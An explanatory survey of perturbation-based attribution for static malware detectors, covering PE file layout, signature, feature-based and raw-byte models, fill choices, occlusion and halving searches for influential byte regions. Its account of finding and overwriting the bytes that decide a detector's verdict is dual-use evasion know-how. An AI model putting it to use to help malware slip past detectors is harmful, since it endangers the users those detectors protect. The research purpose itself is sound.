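# Perturbation-based attribution for malware detectors: estimating which byte regions drive a verdict

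## Executable files, malware detectors and the attribution question

Perturbation-based attribution estimates which parts of an input produced a model's output. An investigator changes some parts of the input, records how the output changes, and after many such trials gives each part a score for its influence. Most people who rely on a malware detector, a program that labels executable files malicious or benign, can only submit files and read the results. The method suits this setting because it does not require access to the model's inner workings.

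Much of the research concerns Windows programs and static detectors, which read a file without running it. A dynamic detector runs the program in an instrumented environment and records what it does. In *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) avoided dynamic analysis because it takes a lot of computing and because some malware behaves differently once it detects the environment. A static detector can also stop a program before it runs.

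### The layout of a PE file

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format, which consists of headers followed by sections of code and data. The file begins with a DOS header and a short DOS program, called the stub, which are kept only for compatibility with DOS, the operating system that preceded Windows. Windows now uses almost nothing in them except a pointer to the PE headers.

Those headers summarise the program. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) lists their main fields: the type of processor, the number of sections, the version of the linker that assembled the file, the size of the code, the address where execution begins, and pointers to tables later in the file. A section table follows, with the name, offset and size of each section.

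The sections hold the program's code and data. By the convention that Microsoft documents, .text contains the compiled code, .data the global variables, .rdata read-only data such as text strings, and .rsrc resources such as icons and menus. The import table lists the functions that the program uses from other libraries, which gives some idea of what the program can do. It has its own section name, .idata, but linkers commonly merge it into .rdata. The Windows loader ignores section names, and much malware has no section called .text.

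Some bytes in the file serve no purpose for the loader. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) describes slack bytes, which fill the gaps that alignment rules leave between sections, and the overlay, which is data appended after the last section. Both are legal and can hold any data.

Most of this order is optional. Raff and colleagues observe that only the DOS header has a fixed place; pointers locate the rest of the file, and a programmer who corrects them can rearrange it almost freely. Offset 300,000 may therefore fall in code in one file and in an icon in another. A claim about influential bytes means little until someone maps the offsets onto the particular file's layout.

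Packing makes the map even less useful. A packer compresses or encrypts a program so that it unpacks itself when run. UPX, a common packer, puts the compressed program in a section called UPX1 and reserves an empty section, UPX0, to unpack it into. Plenty of legitimate software is packed too, so packing alone doesn't show that a file is malicious. A static detector receives only the packed bytes, so an attribution can identify a region of compressed data but not the instructions inside it.

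### Three kinds of static detector

The oldest kind of detector matches byte signatures. *Malformer* (Howard, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a signature as an identifier that analysts derive from a known malicious file, such as a byte pattern, a hash of the file or a sequence of instructions. *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* (2025) describes a rule in YARA, a widely used matching tool, as metadata, a list of strings or patterns, and a logical condition stating which of them must occur. Signatures catch what analysts have already seen, but a small change to the code can be enough to break the match.

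A feature-based model computes features from the file and then classifies them. The standard feature set comes from EMBER, the dataset that Anderson and Roth published with features of 1.1 million files. Five of its eight feature groups depend on parsing the PE structure: general file information, header fields, imported functions, exported functions, and the properties of each section. The other three need no parsing: a count of each byte value, a histogram that pairs byte values with local entropy (a measure of randomness that is high in compressed or encrypted data), and statistics about the text strings. The classifier is usually a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no tests on the features. Training adds the trees one at a time, fitting each to correct the errors of those before it, and the sum of their outputs gives the score.

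*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) updated the feature set, which now represents a file as 2,568 numbers, up from 2,381. The additions include details of the digital signature and 88 features that record errors and warnings from the parser. This complicates attribution, because overwriting one run of bytes may change dozens of features at once. It changes the byte counts, perhaps the entropy and the strings, and, if the run lies in a header, the parser's warnings as well.

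Raw-byte models take a file's bytes as input without parsing them. The reference model is MalConv, which Raff and colleagues published in October 2017 and presented in 2018. Its first step, the embedding, turns each byte value into a list of eight numbers learned during training, because the numerical distance between two byte values has no meaning in itself. Then 128 filters, each a learned pattern, pass over the file in windows of 500 bytes, and each filter produces one number per window. In a step called gating, this number is multiplied by the output of a partner filter, which lies between 0 and 1 and so can switch the first filter off. The network keeps only each filter's largest value across the file, and a small final layer turns the resulting 128 values into one score. The original model read at most the first 2 million bytes, or 4,000 windows, of which no more than 128 can contribute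 to the score. The 2017 paper reports 134,632 trainable parameters, but the layout described here has a little over a million, in line with later counts.

Several laboratories built variations over the next three years, mostly with shorter inputs to save memory. By contrast, MalConv2, which Raff, Fleshman and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection*, accepts files of more than 100 million bytes. It also adds a mechanism that lets the whole file's content suppress the signal from one place in it. They give the example of encryption routines, which are more suspicious in a program that also accesses the file system.

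The newer models use transformers, the architecture behind large language models, in which every position in a sequence can draw on the others. MalwareFormer, which Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) present in *Bytes to Threats*, adapts a transformer pre-trained on the bytes of images. It takes only the beginning of a file, which seems to be enough for their data, since accuracy was 98.13% with the first 50,000 bytes and 98.48% with the first 200,000. In their comparison, it raised false alarms on 1.94% of benign files, against 3.56% for MalConv. The similarly named Malformer combines image, audio, text and graph representations of a program, so it is not a pure raw-byte model.

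*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026) still uses MalConv as a baseline, alongside gradient-boosted trees. But raw-byte models have not displaced feature-based ones. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same data and ranked them on accuracy, ageing, robustness and speed combined. Trees trained on EMBER features ranked first. An attribution method that worked only on neural networks could not be applied to the strongest detector in that comparison.

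### Scores, labels and black-box access

A detector can return a score, which is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for files that look more malicious, or only a label, malicious or benign. Most learned detectors compute a score f(x) for a file x and label the file malicious if f(x) is at least a threshold t, and benign otherwise. For example, Ponte and colleagues set t for models that output a probability, such as MalConv, so that each would label 1% of benign files malicious.

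In the literature, "binary" can mean either a two-way verdict or an executable file. This causes some confusion, especially when a paper uses both senses.

A detector is a black box to someone who can submit any file and read the output but cannot see the code, the parameters or the gradients (the rates at which the score would change with small changes to the input). Papers differ on what the output includes. Ponte and colleagues describe the black-box setting as access to scores, but many people get less. VirusTotal, a service that runs a submitted file through about 70 antivirus products, returns a verdict and a threat name for each product, and the sample report that Joyce and colleagues print contains no scores. These products mix signatures, hand-written heuristics and machine learning, so the person submitting the file may not know which kind of detector produced a verdict.

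Whether a detector returns a score or only a label matters a good deal for attribution. Suppose a file scores 0.97, the threshold is 0.5, and overwriting one region lowers the score to 0.62. An investigator who can see the scores learns that overwriting the region lowered the score by 0.35. If the detector returns only labels, the investigator sees "malicious" both before and after the change, and the query seems to have revealed nothing.

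Black-box detectors also change over time. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal detected at first, but that enough products detected on a re-scan at least 30 days later to count as malware. An attribution therefore applies only to the detector as it was when queried. If someone spreads the queries for a single file over several weeks, the result may be an average over two versions of the detector.

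### The attribution question

An investigator who can query a detector f divides a file x into regions numbered 1 to d. Each region is a contiguous run of bytes treated as one unit, such as a whole section or a block of 4,096 bytes. The task is to assign each region i a weight w_i that measures its contribution to the verdict on x. A positive weight means that the region pushes the verdict towards malicious, and a negative weight means that it pushes the verdict towards benign. The investigator estimates the weights using only the outputs of f on x and on altered copies of x. The copies do not have to work as programs, because a static detector never runs them.

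This fixes the form of the answer but not how to divide the credit. For example, a YARA rule might fire only when a file contains two particular strings. Overwriting either string flips the verdict, so each appears to deserve full credit for the same verdict. Even for a detector this simple, the weights depend partly on a convention for dividing credit, and also on what the investigator writes in place of the original bytes.

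An answer of this kind is a local explanation, meaning that it concerns one file. In *Instance Attack*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2022) fit a simple linear model to a detector's outputs on altered copies of a single program, and they expect the model to match the detector only around that program. A global explanation describes the detector's behaviour over files in general, and building a stand-in for the whole detector requires a large and representative collection of files. The two explanations can easily differ, since a detector that relies mostly on headers across a thousand files may still flag another file because of a string in its data section. Averaging local explanations over a good sample of files does support a general claim about the detector, but it does not guarantee that the claim holds for any particular file.

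Gradient methods address a similar local question. Integrated gradients, which Perasso and colleagues apply to MalConv and a second network, adds up the model's gradients along a path from an empty file to the real one. Both this method and the technique in the original MalConv paper, which finds the window that supplied the largest value for each filter, require access to the network itself. Gradients don't work on boosted trees, even for an owner who has every parameter, because the trees' score moves in steps and is flat in between. They don't work on signatures either, because a signature either matches or does not. Queries work on all of these detectors but require many more runs.

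Analysts have the most immediate use for the weights. Files that a detector scores as suspicious go into a queue, and an analyst must work out what each one does. Raff and colleagues cite an estimate that characterising a single file can take more than 10 hours. Even rough weights for each region can suggest where to start reading. But they don't help, and may do harm, if the detector reached the right verdict for an irrelevant reason and the analyst mistakes the highlighted bytes for the malicious ones.

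Developers want to find those irrelevant reasons before they deploy a model. Raff and colleagues report that when the benign training files come mainly from a clean Windows installation, models learn to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign". *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* reports a more recent case from macOS. In the training period, 65% of the malware but none of the benign packages came as universal binaries, which are single files with code for two types of processor. A model trained on headers used that difference to separate the two classes almost perfectly in validation, with an AUC of 0.999 (the AUC is the chance that a random malicious file scores above a random benign one). On the newest two weeks of files, where only 17% of the malware was universal, the AUC fell to 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. Attribution weights concentrated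 on the header fields in file after file would have been a reason to look more closely before deployment. A developer has the model's internals and could use gradients where they exist, but a product that combines trees, rules and networks may be easier to examine from the outside.

Robustness testers also ask which byte regions drive a verdict, but they do so to find weaknesses before attackers do. A detector is fragile if its verdict rests on bytes that a malware author could change without affecting what the program does. Sun and colleagues estimated region weights for this purpose, using only the outputs of their target detector, MalConv. They looked for the parts of a file that most influenced the verdict, whether or not those parts were related to the harm the program does.

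## What it means to remove a region from a file

Region weights describe how a detector behaves when parts of a file are missing, but a detector accepts only a complete sequence of bytes. The investigator therefore has to decide where each region begins and ends, and which bytes to write in place of a removed region. Both decisions affect the weights, and a large weight can come from either of them rather than from anything suspicious in the file.

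### Masks and the map back to a file

The d regions of a file x do not overlap, and together they cover the whole file. A mask z is a list of d ones and zeros, written z ∈ {0,1}^d, where z_i = 1 keeps region i and z_i = 0 removes it. A map h turns each mask back into a file. If byte j lies in region i, then

h(z)_j = x_j if z_i = 1, and h(z)_j = b_j if z_i = 0,

where b_j is a fill byte that the investigator has chosen. The mask of all ones gives back the original file, and the mask of all zeros gives a file that consists entirely of fill.

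Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a file of two bytes, 0x11 and 0x22, each a region. They fill removed regions with zeros, so the mask (0,1) produces the file 0x0022, (1,0) produces 0x1100 and (0,0) produces 0x0000.

The investigator can now study f(h(z)), which takes d ones and zeros as input instead of millions of bytes. Ten regions allow 1,024 masks and fifty allow about 10^15, so with more than a few regions it is only practical to query a sample of the masks. Methods differ in which masks they query and how they turn the outputs into weights, but all of them test the detector only on files that h produces.

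The approach comes from work on images. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) describes how LIME, a general method for explaining single predictions, divides a picture into superpixels, or groups of similar pixels. LIME masks some of them at random, fills each with its mean colour or a fixed replacement colour, and fits a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the original model's output from the mask. Files have no good equivalent of a mean colour, because averaging the bytes of a code section gives another byte with an unrelated meaning.

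SHAP, a widely used attribution method, depends on the same choices. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, point out that its formal guarantees hold only after the analyst has fixed the units, the rule for missing units, the background data and the map h. Different choices give different attributions for the same detector and file. They use EMBER features as units rather than runs of bytes. An analyst can replace some features without damaging the file, although the result may be a combination that no real file would have. This requires access to the feature vector, so an analyst who can only submit files has to work with bytes.

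### Where to cut

The simplest method is to divide a file into regions of equal length, such as ten 20 KB regions for a 200 KB file. This works on any file, including packed and damaged ones, and requires no knowledge of the format. Equal lengths also prevent a region from getting a larger weight merely because it has more bytes.

The drawback is that the boundaries don't depend on the file's contents. In the sample record that Anderson and Roth print, the headers take up 1,024 bytes and the .text section 3,584. If .text comes directly after the headers, as it usually does, the first 4,096 bytes of that file contain all the headers and six-sevenths of the code. A single weight for those 4,096 bytes could not separate the effect of the headers from the effect of the code.

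Region boundaries can also split bytes that the detector reads as a unit. With MalConv's 500-byte windows and regions of 4,096 bytes, a region boundary coincides with a window boundary only once every 512,000 bytes. Almost every region boundary therefore falls inside a window, and overwriting the region on either side alters that window. If that window decides the verdict, both regions appear responsible, whereas a grid that started a few hundred bytes later might attribute the verdict to a single region.

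Cutting a file at section boundaries usually gives a small number of regions that mean something to an analyst. A file with eight sections and one region for the headers has only 512 masks, so an investigator could query them all. But sections vary greatly in size, and an analyst learns very little from a large weight for a section that makes up 90% of the file. The overlay and the slack between sections need their own regions. Section names are arbitrary, so a region called .text may not contain the code.

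A disassembler translates machine code back into readable instructions and can divide the code into smaller regions called basic blocks. A basic block is a run of instructions with one entry and one exit. Each block does one small piece of work, so a heavily weighted block shows an analyst which instructions to examine. However, the blocks are tiny. The three that Sun and colleagues show are 37, 7 and 8 bytes long, and at that average size 200 KB of code would contain about 12,000 regions.

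Basic blocks also exist only in code, so headers, data and resources must be divided another way. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues used basic blocks for code and 1 KB pieces for data. Disassembly also requires a reasonably intact file. Sun and colleagues could not disassemble the files in the Microsoft malware collection they trained on, because the collection omits the PE headers. In a packed file, a disassembler can find the blocks of the unpacking routine but not those of the hidden program.

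Region size can change the result even when the boundaries cause no problems. Suppose a detector outputs 0.9 if a certain string occurs anywhere in the file and 0.1 otherwise, and the file contains the string at offsets 1,000 and 5,000. With 4,096-byte regions, removing either copy leaves the other, so the score stays at 0.9 and the string appears irrelevant. With 8,192-byte regions, both copies lie in the first region, and removing it lowers the score by 0.8. For the same reason, adding up the effects of removing small regions one at a time, which are zero here, does not give the effect of removing the whole section that contains them.

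This affects how to interpret *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018), which searched 40,000 malicious files for the most influential stretch of 1,024 to 2,048 bytes and overwrote it. The stretch averaged less than 0.5% of the file. Accuracy hardly changed for MalConv or for an n-gram model, which classifies files by their short byte sequences. Only 0.13% of the files evaded the n-gram model.

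The experiment suggests that few files have a single piece of up to 2 KB that determines the verdict, but larger regions could still matter. The evidence is weaker for MalConv, because the search for influential regions used only the n-gram model. Sun and colleagues later found a few regions with substantial weights, using regions of 4 to 8 KB and a copy of MalConv they had trained themselves.

### What to write in place of the missing bytes

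Every position in a file holds a value from 0 to 255, and none of these values means "nothing here". MalConv has such a value internally, because it pads short files with 256, which no real byte can take. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) compared two blank inputs on a version of MalConv that reads 1 MB. An input of only padding produced a null response, but a file of zeros received a malware confidence of 20%, so zeros are not neutral for this network. If a file scores 0.97 and its fully zeroed copy scores 0.20, the regions together account for a fall of 0.77, and the remaining 0.20 comes from the zeros.

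An outsider cannot write the value 256 into the middle of a file. The available fills each ask the detector a different question.

Replacing a region with zeros shows what the detector would output if the region were blank padding, which real PE files often contain. A region already full of zeros does not change, so the score stays the same even if the detector relies heavily on that region. For a feature-based model, zeroing 4 KB of a 200 KB file can also raise the share of zero bytes by two percentage points, and it usually lowers the entropy.

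Filling a region with random bytes tests what a detector would output if the region contained compressed or encrypted data, which looks much like random bytes to a static detector. A detector that has learned to associate high entropy with packed malware may then raise its score. Fleshman and colleagues also tried filling regions with bytes from benign files, partly to check that their detectors were not simply reacting to high entropy.

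Filling the region with benign bytes tests whether familiar harmless content would change the verdict. A fall in the score can then come from losing the old content, adding the new, or both. Fleshman and colleagues made the test as severe as they could by taking the bytes from benign files in their models' own training data, which an outsider would not normally have. Even so, neither random nor benign bytes had much effect on their two learned models, while the four commercial antivirus products in the same test lost more accuracy. With either fill, h(z) also depends on which bytes are drawn, so it makes sense to average the score over several draws.

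Deletion seems closest to real removal, but it moves everything that follows, so the section table points to the wrong places. In MalConv, deleting 4,096 bytes shifts the rest of the file by 96 bytes relative to the 500-byte windows, so all the later content is divided differently among them. The change in the score then reflects both the loss of the region and the shift. Deletion avoids this only at the end of a file, where MalConv's padding replaces the missing bytes.

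The choice of fill can reverse the sign of a region's measured effect. Suppose a detector starts from 0.2, adds 0.5 for a suspicious string, adds 0.2 if any region looks random, and subtracts 0.1 for text typical of commercial software. A file whose only relevant feature is the string scores 0.7. The table shows how far the score falls when an investigator overwrites either the region containing the string or a region that doesn't affect the original score. The benign fill includes the commercial text.

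| Fill | Fall for the region with the string | Fall for the other region |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.5 | 0 |
| Random bytes | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Benign bytes | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The irrelevant region appears to push the verdict towards benign when the fill is random and towards malicious when the fill is benign. These figures are not mistakes, but interpreting them requires knowing the fill. If a region's weight stays large under several fills, it is less likely to be a product of one of them.

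### Missingness bias

Researchers call the distortion in the right-hand column missingness bias, meaning that the model reacts to the fill itself as well as to the loss of the original content. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give a medical example in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. A model correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but its answer changes to "healthy" when they black out unrelated parts of the scan, although the tumour is still visible.

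They measure the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class before and after masking. Let p_c be the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c the share after random masking. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of q_c ln(q_c / p_c), which is zero if the shares are the same. For example, if a detector labels 50% of a collection malicious before masking and 80% after, the bias is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

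Their correction, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its outputs. It takes the logits (the raw class scores that the model converts to probabilities), multiplies them by a matrix and adds a constant to each. Training chooses the matrix and constants so that the adjusted prediction on a masked input matches the model's prediction on the intact input. This problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Since the bias varies with the amount of masking, they recommend a separate correction for each masking rate.

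On one of the three image datasets, the correction reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.0088. Filling the masked areas with the average pixel value, which looks more natural than black, only reduced it to 0.097. The tests on tables of patient data are closer to malware detection because they used XGBoost, a gradient-boosted tree model. On one of these datasets, the correction reduced the bias from 0.102 to about 0.00002, while XGBoost's own method for handling missing values increased it to 0.213. On the brain scans, retraining the model on masked inputs worked better than the correction.

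All these tests used medical images, text or tables rather than executable files, so the method might not transfer well to them. It also needs logits, or scores from which to calculate them, and therefore cannot correct a detector that returns only labels.

A harder problem is that the measure counts any shift in the predictions as bias. If masking removes half of a malicious program, a good detector might rightly give the rest a lower score. The correction would counteract that drop, because its training target is the verdict on the intact file. A doctor can identify the irrelevant parts of a brain scan and check whether masking them changes the prediction, but in malware detection the irrelevant regions are what the investigator is trying to find.

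For a detector with a single score, such a correction would only multiply the logit by one number and add another. A linear surrogate fitted to the corrected logits would have every weight multiplied by the same number, so the ranking of the regions would stay the same as long as that number is positive. The ranking could change only if the investigator used separate corrections for different masking rates or fitted the surrogate to the score instead of the logit.

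### A weight of 0.93 on the file header

Sun and colleagues also applied their method to the gradient-boosted model that Anderson and Roth released with EMBER. They chose a malicious file that the model scored at 0.839, divided it into 4,096-byte regions, and removed regions by replacing their bytes with zeros. The first region, which contains the PE header, received a weight of 0.93. The next-largest weights by magnitude were about −0.03, for the regions at offsets 57,344 and 49,152. Sun and colleagues concluded that the model bases its decision on false causes, because the header received nearly all the weight even though the file contained malicious function calls.

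The weight of 0.93 cannot be the drop in score from removing the region, because the file's score is only 0.839. The weight is a coefficient from a linear fit, which can overshoot the actual drop. The surrogate adds up the weights of the regions that are present and has no constant term. If it matches the detector on the original file, the weights of all the other regions must add up to about −0.09.

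A bigger problem with the fill is that overwriting one region can remove most of the information the model receives about the file, including information stored in other regions. Zeroing the first 4 KB erases the "MZ" signature at the start of the file, the pointer to the PE header, the header itself and normally the section table. A parser then can't read the file's structure or locate the import table, which may still be intact further on. Of the 2,351 numbers that this version of EMBER computes, 1,735 belong to feature groups that require a parsed file, and 1,280 of those describe imports.

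The extractor's next step depends on its version. For version 3, the latest, Joyce and colleagues state that a PE file that cannot be parsed still yields general file information, string features and the two byte histograms. Non-PE files yield the same four groups, and every entry after the first 696 in their 2,568-entry feature vectors is zero. The general information includes the file's first four bytes, which help identify its type, so zeroing the header would also erase that clue.

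Sun and colleagues tested a 2018 model that used version 1. Anderson and Roth say which features need parsing but not what the extractor returns when parsing fails. Elastic, which hosted the EMBER code until it archived the project in April 2026, does not cover this in its guide to the code either. It warns that a model gives unpredictable results when its features come from a different version of the parsing library than the one used in training.

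Sun and colleagues obtained a weight, so the files with a zeroed header must have received scores. Perhaps the extractor filled the missing features with default values, and the model scored those. Or the surrounding software may have recorded a failed extraction as a score of zero, in which case the weight would reflect an error code rather than the model's output. Such failures are easy to overlook. Ponte and colleagues (2024) observe that most proposed detection techniques hide crashes during feature extraction by discarding the files that caused them.

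The 0.93 shows that this file's high score depended on the first 4 KB, but not that the model relied on header fields such as the timestamp or linker version. Zeroing those bytes may also have removed the imports and section properties, and a list of imported functions is reasonable evidence for a detector to use.

The small weights outside the header fit better with a model that used the header's own fields, or with evidence spread over so many regions that no single one mattered much, than with a model that relied on the import table. If the region with the import table had decided the verdict whenever the header was intact, it should have received a large weight of its own, provided that the fit included enough files with an intact header.

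Two further tests could help decide between these explanations. One is to zero the first 4 KB of many other files, both benign and malicious. If they all end up with similar low scores, the header will seem to dominate every file that the model detects, whatever the header contains. By contrast, Joyce and colleagues note that many malicious files do not parse correctly, and a different detector that had learned to associate parsing failures with malware might give the header a negative weight. The other test is to replace individual header fields with different valid values, so that the file still parses. A large fall in the score would then be much better evidence that the model relies on the header itself.

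## Removing one region at a time

The simplest masks to interpret are those that remove a single region. The occlusion effect of region i is the fall in the score when an investigator overwrites that region and leaves the rest of the file intact:

Δ_i = f(h(1, …, 1, …, 1)) − f(h(1, …, 0, …, 1)), with the single 0 in position i.

Measuring all d effects takes d + 1 queries, one for the original file and one for each region. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which describes 26 attribution methods in a common notation, lists only one other approach that needs as few queries, which is to add one region at a time to a blank input. Shapley values and LIME's surrogate require all 2^d masks when computed exactly.

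The two low-compute procedures can give completely different results. Suppose two regions each contain one suspicious string, and a detector outputs 0.9 when its rule matches and 0.1 otherwise. The table shows each region's estimated effect.

| Rule | Removing the region from the file | Adding the region to a blank file |
|---|---|---|
| Either string is enough | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both strings must occur | 0.8 | 0 |

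*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) calls the effect in the top row saturation. One string alone raises the score as far as it will go, so removing the other changes nothing. In the paper's small example network, the gradient is also zero, so an owner who could compute gradients would still miss both inputs.

Scoring one more file, a blank one made entirely of fill, gives a rough check for such interactions. If the score is a sum of separate contributions from each region, the occlusion effects add up to the original file's score minus the blank file's score. In the example that difference is 0.8, but the effects add up to 0 under the first rule and 1.6 under the second. The check can miss interactions that cancel out.

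The reverse procedure, restoring one region to a blank file, is less useful for feature-based models because the file will not parse unless that region contains the headers.

Even d + 1 queries can be too many. A 1 MiB file has 512 regions of 2,048 bytes and needs 513 queries, so 40,000 such files need about 20 million.

### Searching by halves

The search for influential bytes in malware began with antivirus signatures. In *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2016) changed individual bytes in known malicious files and recorded which changes stopped an antivirus product from detecting the files. To save time, they first changed large parts of a file and examined a part more closely only if the change affected the verdict. They tested the method on ClamAV, an open-source scanner whose signatures are public, and about half of the signatures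 they reconstructed matched the originals almost perfectly.

Fleshman and colleagues adapted this idea in 2018 to find one contiguous region, using scores where a detector provides them. Their search works as follows:

1. Take the whole file as the current window.
2. Split the window into two halves. Make two copies of the original file, one with the left half overwritten and one with the right half overwritten.
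3. Query both copies. The half whose loss gives the lower score becomes the new window.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the window is no longer than the target size.

Each round uses two queries and halves the window. Nine rounds reduce 1 MiB to 2,048 bytes, so the search takes 18 queries. The paper's pseudocode stops one round earlier, but its text gives a final window of 1,024 to 2,048 bytes, which requires all nine rounds. A 16 MiB file takes 26 queries, compared with 8,193 to test every region.

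The search compares the two copies with each other, so it never uses the original file's score. That score is still worth querying, because the chosen window's occlusion effect is the original score minus the score without the window, which the last round already measured. Without this effect, an investigator knows where the window is but not whether it matters. The search also doesn't rank the other regions, most of which it never tests separately.

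### When the search fails

The search can miss the most influential region even when regions do not interact. Suppose a detector's score is 0.25 plus the weights of the intact regions, and a file has eight regions. Each of the four regions in the left half has a weight of 0.1. In the right half, one region has a weight of 0.3 and the other three have weights of 0.

The original file scores 0.95. Overwriting the left half lowers the score to 0.55, and overwriting the right half lowers it to 0.65, so the search continues in the left half. After six queries, it ends on a region with a weight of 0.1. Nine queries would have measured the effects of all eight regions and found the one with a weight of 0.3.

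*AttriBoT* (2024), which finds the parts of a text that a language model's answer depends on, also tests large pieces before small ones. It assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences. The equivalent assumption for regions holds exactly in the example above, but the search still fails because the half with the larger total need not contain the largest single weight. *AttriBoT* reduces this risk by keeping several high-scoring paragraphs.

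Negative weights cause a similar error. If one half contains a region with a weight of 0.3 and another with a weight of −0.3, overwriting that half leaves the score unchanged, and the search will choose any half with a small positive total instead.

Redundant evidence causes a different problem. Suppose both halves contain the same string, and either copy is enough for a score of 0.9. Overwriting one half leaves the copy in the other, so both queries return 0.9. Breaking the tie at random does not help, because the discarded half is restored in the next round and its copy keeps the score at 0.9. Every later comparison also ties, so the search can end anywhere in the file.

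If the copies are close together, most rounds narrow the window correctly before the search fails. With copies at offsets 1,000 and 5,000 of a 1 MiB file, the first seven rounds correctly narrow the window to the first 8,192 bytes. The eighth split separates the copies, and the last two rounds tie. In both cases the final window has an occlusion effect of zero, which is a clear sign of failure to anyone who has queried the original file.

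Labels produce ties more often than scores do, because a pair of queries is informative only if exactly one of the two copies changes from malicious to benign. In the eight-region example, with a threshold of 0.5, both copies remain malicious in every round. With other detectors, overwriting half of the file may change both labels to benign.

Fleshman and colleagues allow any rule for breaking ties. In their pseudocode, the search continues in the right half unless the left half gives a strictly lower score, so a search that ties in every round finishes at the last region of the file. If the search finds the last region most important in file after file, repeated ties are the likely reason.

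Labels work much better for a detector that relies on one signature in one place, because then only one of the two copies loses the signature until a split cuts through it. But Wressnegger and colleagues found that their label-only method fails if two signatures match the same file or one signature matches it twice. They considered such cases rare among the products they studied.

### Keeping more than one half

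An obvious improvement is to follow several promising regions at once. *TracLLM* (2025), another method for tracing a language model's output to its sources, repeatedly scores groups of texts, discards the unimportant groups and divides the rest until it has found a chosen number of texts. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) applies a similar search to very large images. At each level, it keeps every region whose effect is more than a quarter of the largest effect at that level. It ignores the sign of the effect, so regions that lower the score also qualify.

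This rule finds the region with a weight of 0.3 in the example. At the first level, it keeps both halves, which have effects of 0.4 and 0.3. At the second level, the four pairs have effects of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0, and the rule keeps the first three. At the third level, it tests the six regions in those pairs and finds the one with the largest effect. Including one query for the original file, this takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 6 = 13 queries, four more than testing all eight regions directly.

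The method saves queries only when the input is large and the evidence occupies a small part of it. In tests by Danese and colleagues on synthetic images 8,192 pixels wide, the method used 201 queries when the evidence was in one place and 772 when it was in sixteen. These totals include 127 queries for a regression that ranks the parts the search did not resolve. Sun and colleagues had earlier combined a halving search with regression for malware.

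Redundancy remains a problem even when the search follows more regions. If a detector needs only one of two copies, removing just one has no effect at any level, so neither copy qualifies. Danese and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss redundant evidence and evidence that depends on distant regions.

*AttriBoT* can sometimes avoid this because it deletes low-scoring paragraphs before it tests sentences in the remaining ones. Once a sentence's duplicate is gone, removing the sentence has an effect. But a sentence that matters only in combination with a deleted one will then appear irrelevant.

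Redundancy can greatly increase the number of queries that attribution needs. In *Signature Knowledge Shielding*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added patterns to ClamAV, any one of which was enough for a malicious verdict. They then ran five methods for locating the decisive bytes on 500 detected files, using only labels. The methods needed an average of about 1,400 queries per file without the extra patterns and about 12,000 with patterns that required an exact match. A learned matcher that also accepted similar content raised the average to about 30,500, although the verdicts also changed in less regular ways. The last two averages are underestimates because the experiment stopped every run at 50,000 queries.

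### The 2018 experiment

Fleshman and colleagues developed the halving search to compare how well detectors withstand changes to malicious files. They trained two models, MalConv and an n-gram model with one million features, on about 2 million files, split almost evenly between malicious and benign. They also tested four commercial antivirus products, called AV1 to AV4 because their licences prohibit naming them in a published comparison. None was advertised as based mainly on machine learning. The researchers disabled cloud features that might have uploaded their files.

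The occlusion test used 40,000 malicious files that were not in the two models' training data, though the antivirus companies might have seen them. The search queried only the n-gram model, so the results for the other five detectors depend on whether they rely on the same regions as the n-gram model does.

There were three kinds of occlusion. Undirected occlusion, the control, overwrote a randomly chosen region with random bytes. Targeted random occlusion overwrote the region the search had found with random bytes. Adversarial occlusion overwrote that same region with bytes from a benign training file.

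None of the three kinds of occlusion had much effect on the learned models. About 50 of the 40,000 files (0.13%) escaped the n-gram model, and it had barely classified most of those as malicious before occlusion. All four antivirus products lost detections. AV1 had detected the most files before occlusion and lost the most under every kind. AV4 did best among the four but still performed worse than the learned models.

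The antivirus results are also the only ones that show evidence that the search worked. Targeted random occlusion reduced antivirus detections more than undirected occlusion did, although both used random bytes, so the regions the search found mattered to products it had never queried. The results for the n-gram model and MalConv changed too little under either treatment to show a difference.

A second test in the same paper applied up to ten small changes to each of 1,000 malicious files without affecting what the programs did. The n-gram model missed only 3 of the changed files and MalConv missed 20, while each antivirus product missed between 130 and 783. This supports the finding that the products were more fragile, but it is weaker evidence of which parts of a file the models rely on, since many of the changes added or renamed content instead of removing it.

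### Dispersed or duplicated evidence

Fleshman and colleagues suggest that the learned models were robust because they used features spread throughout the file. They argue that overwriting a small part with benign content should have had more effect if the models had relied on that part. They contrast this with signatures, which vendors make specific to avoid false alarms. They also point out that malicious behaviour usually involves several parts of a program, such as code in one section and the functions it calls, which are listed in the import table.

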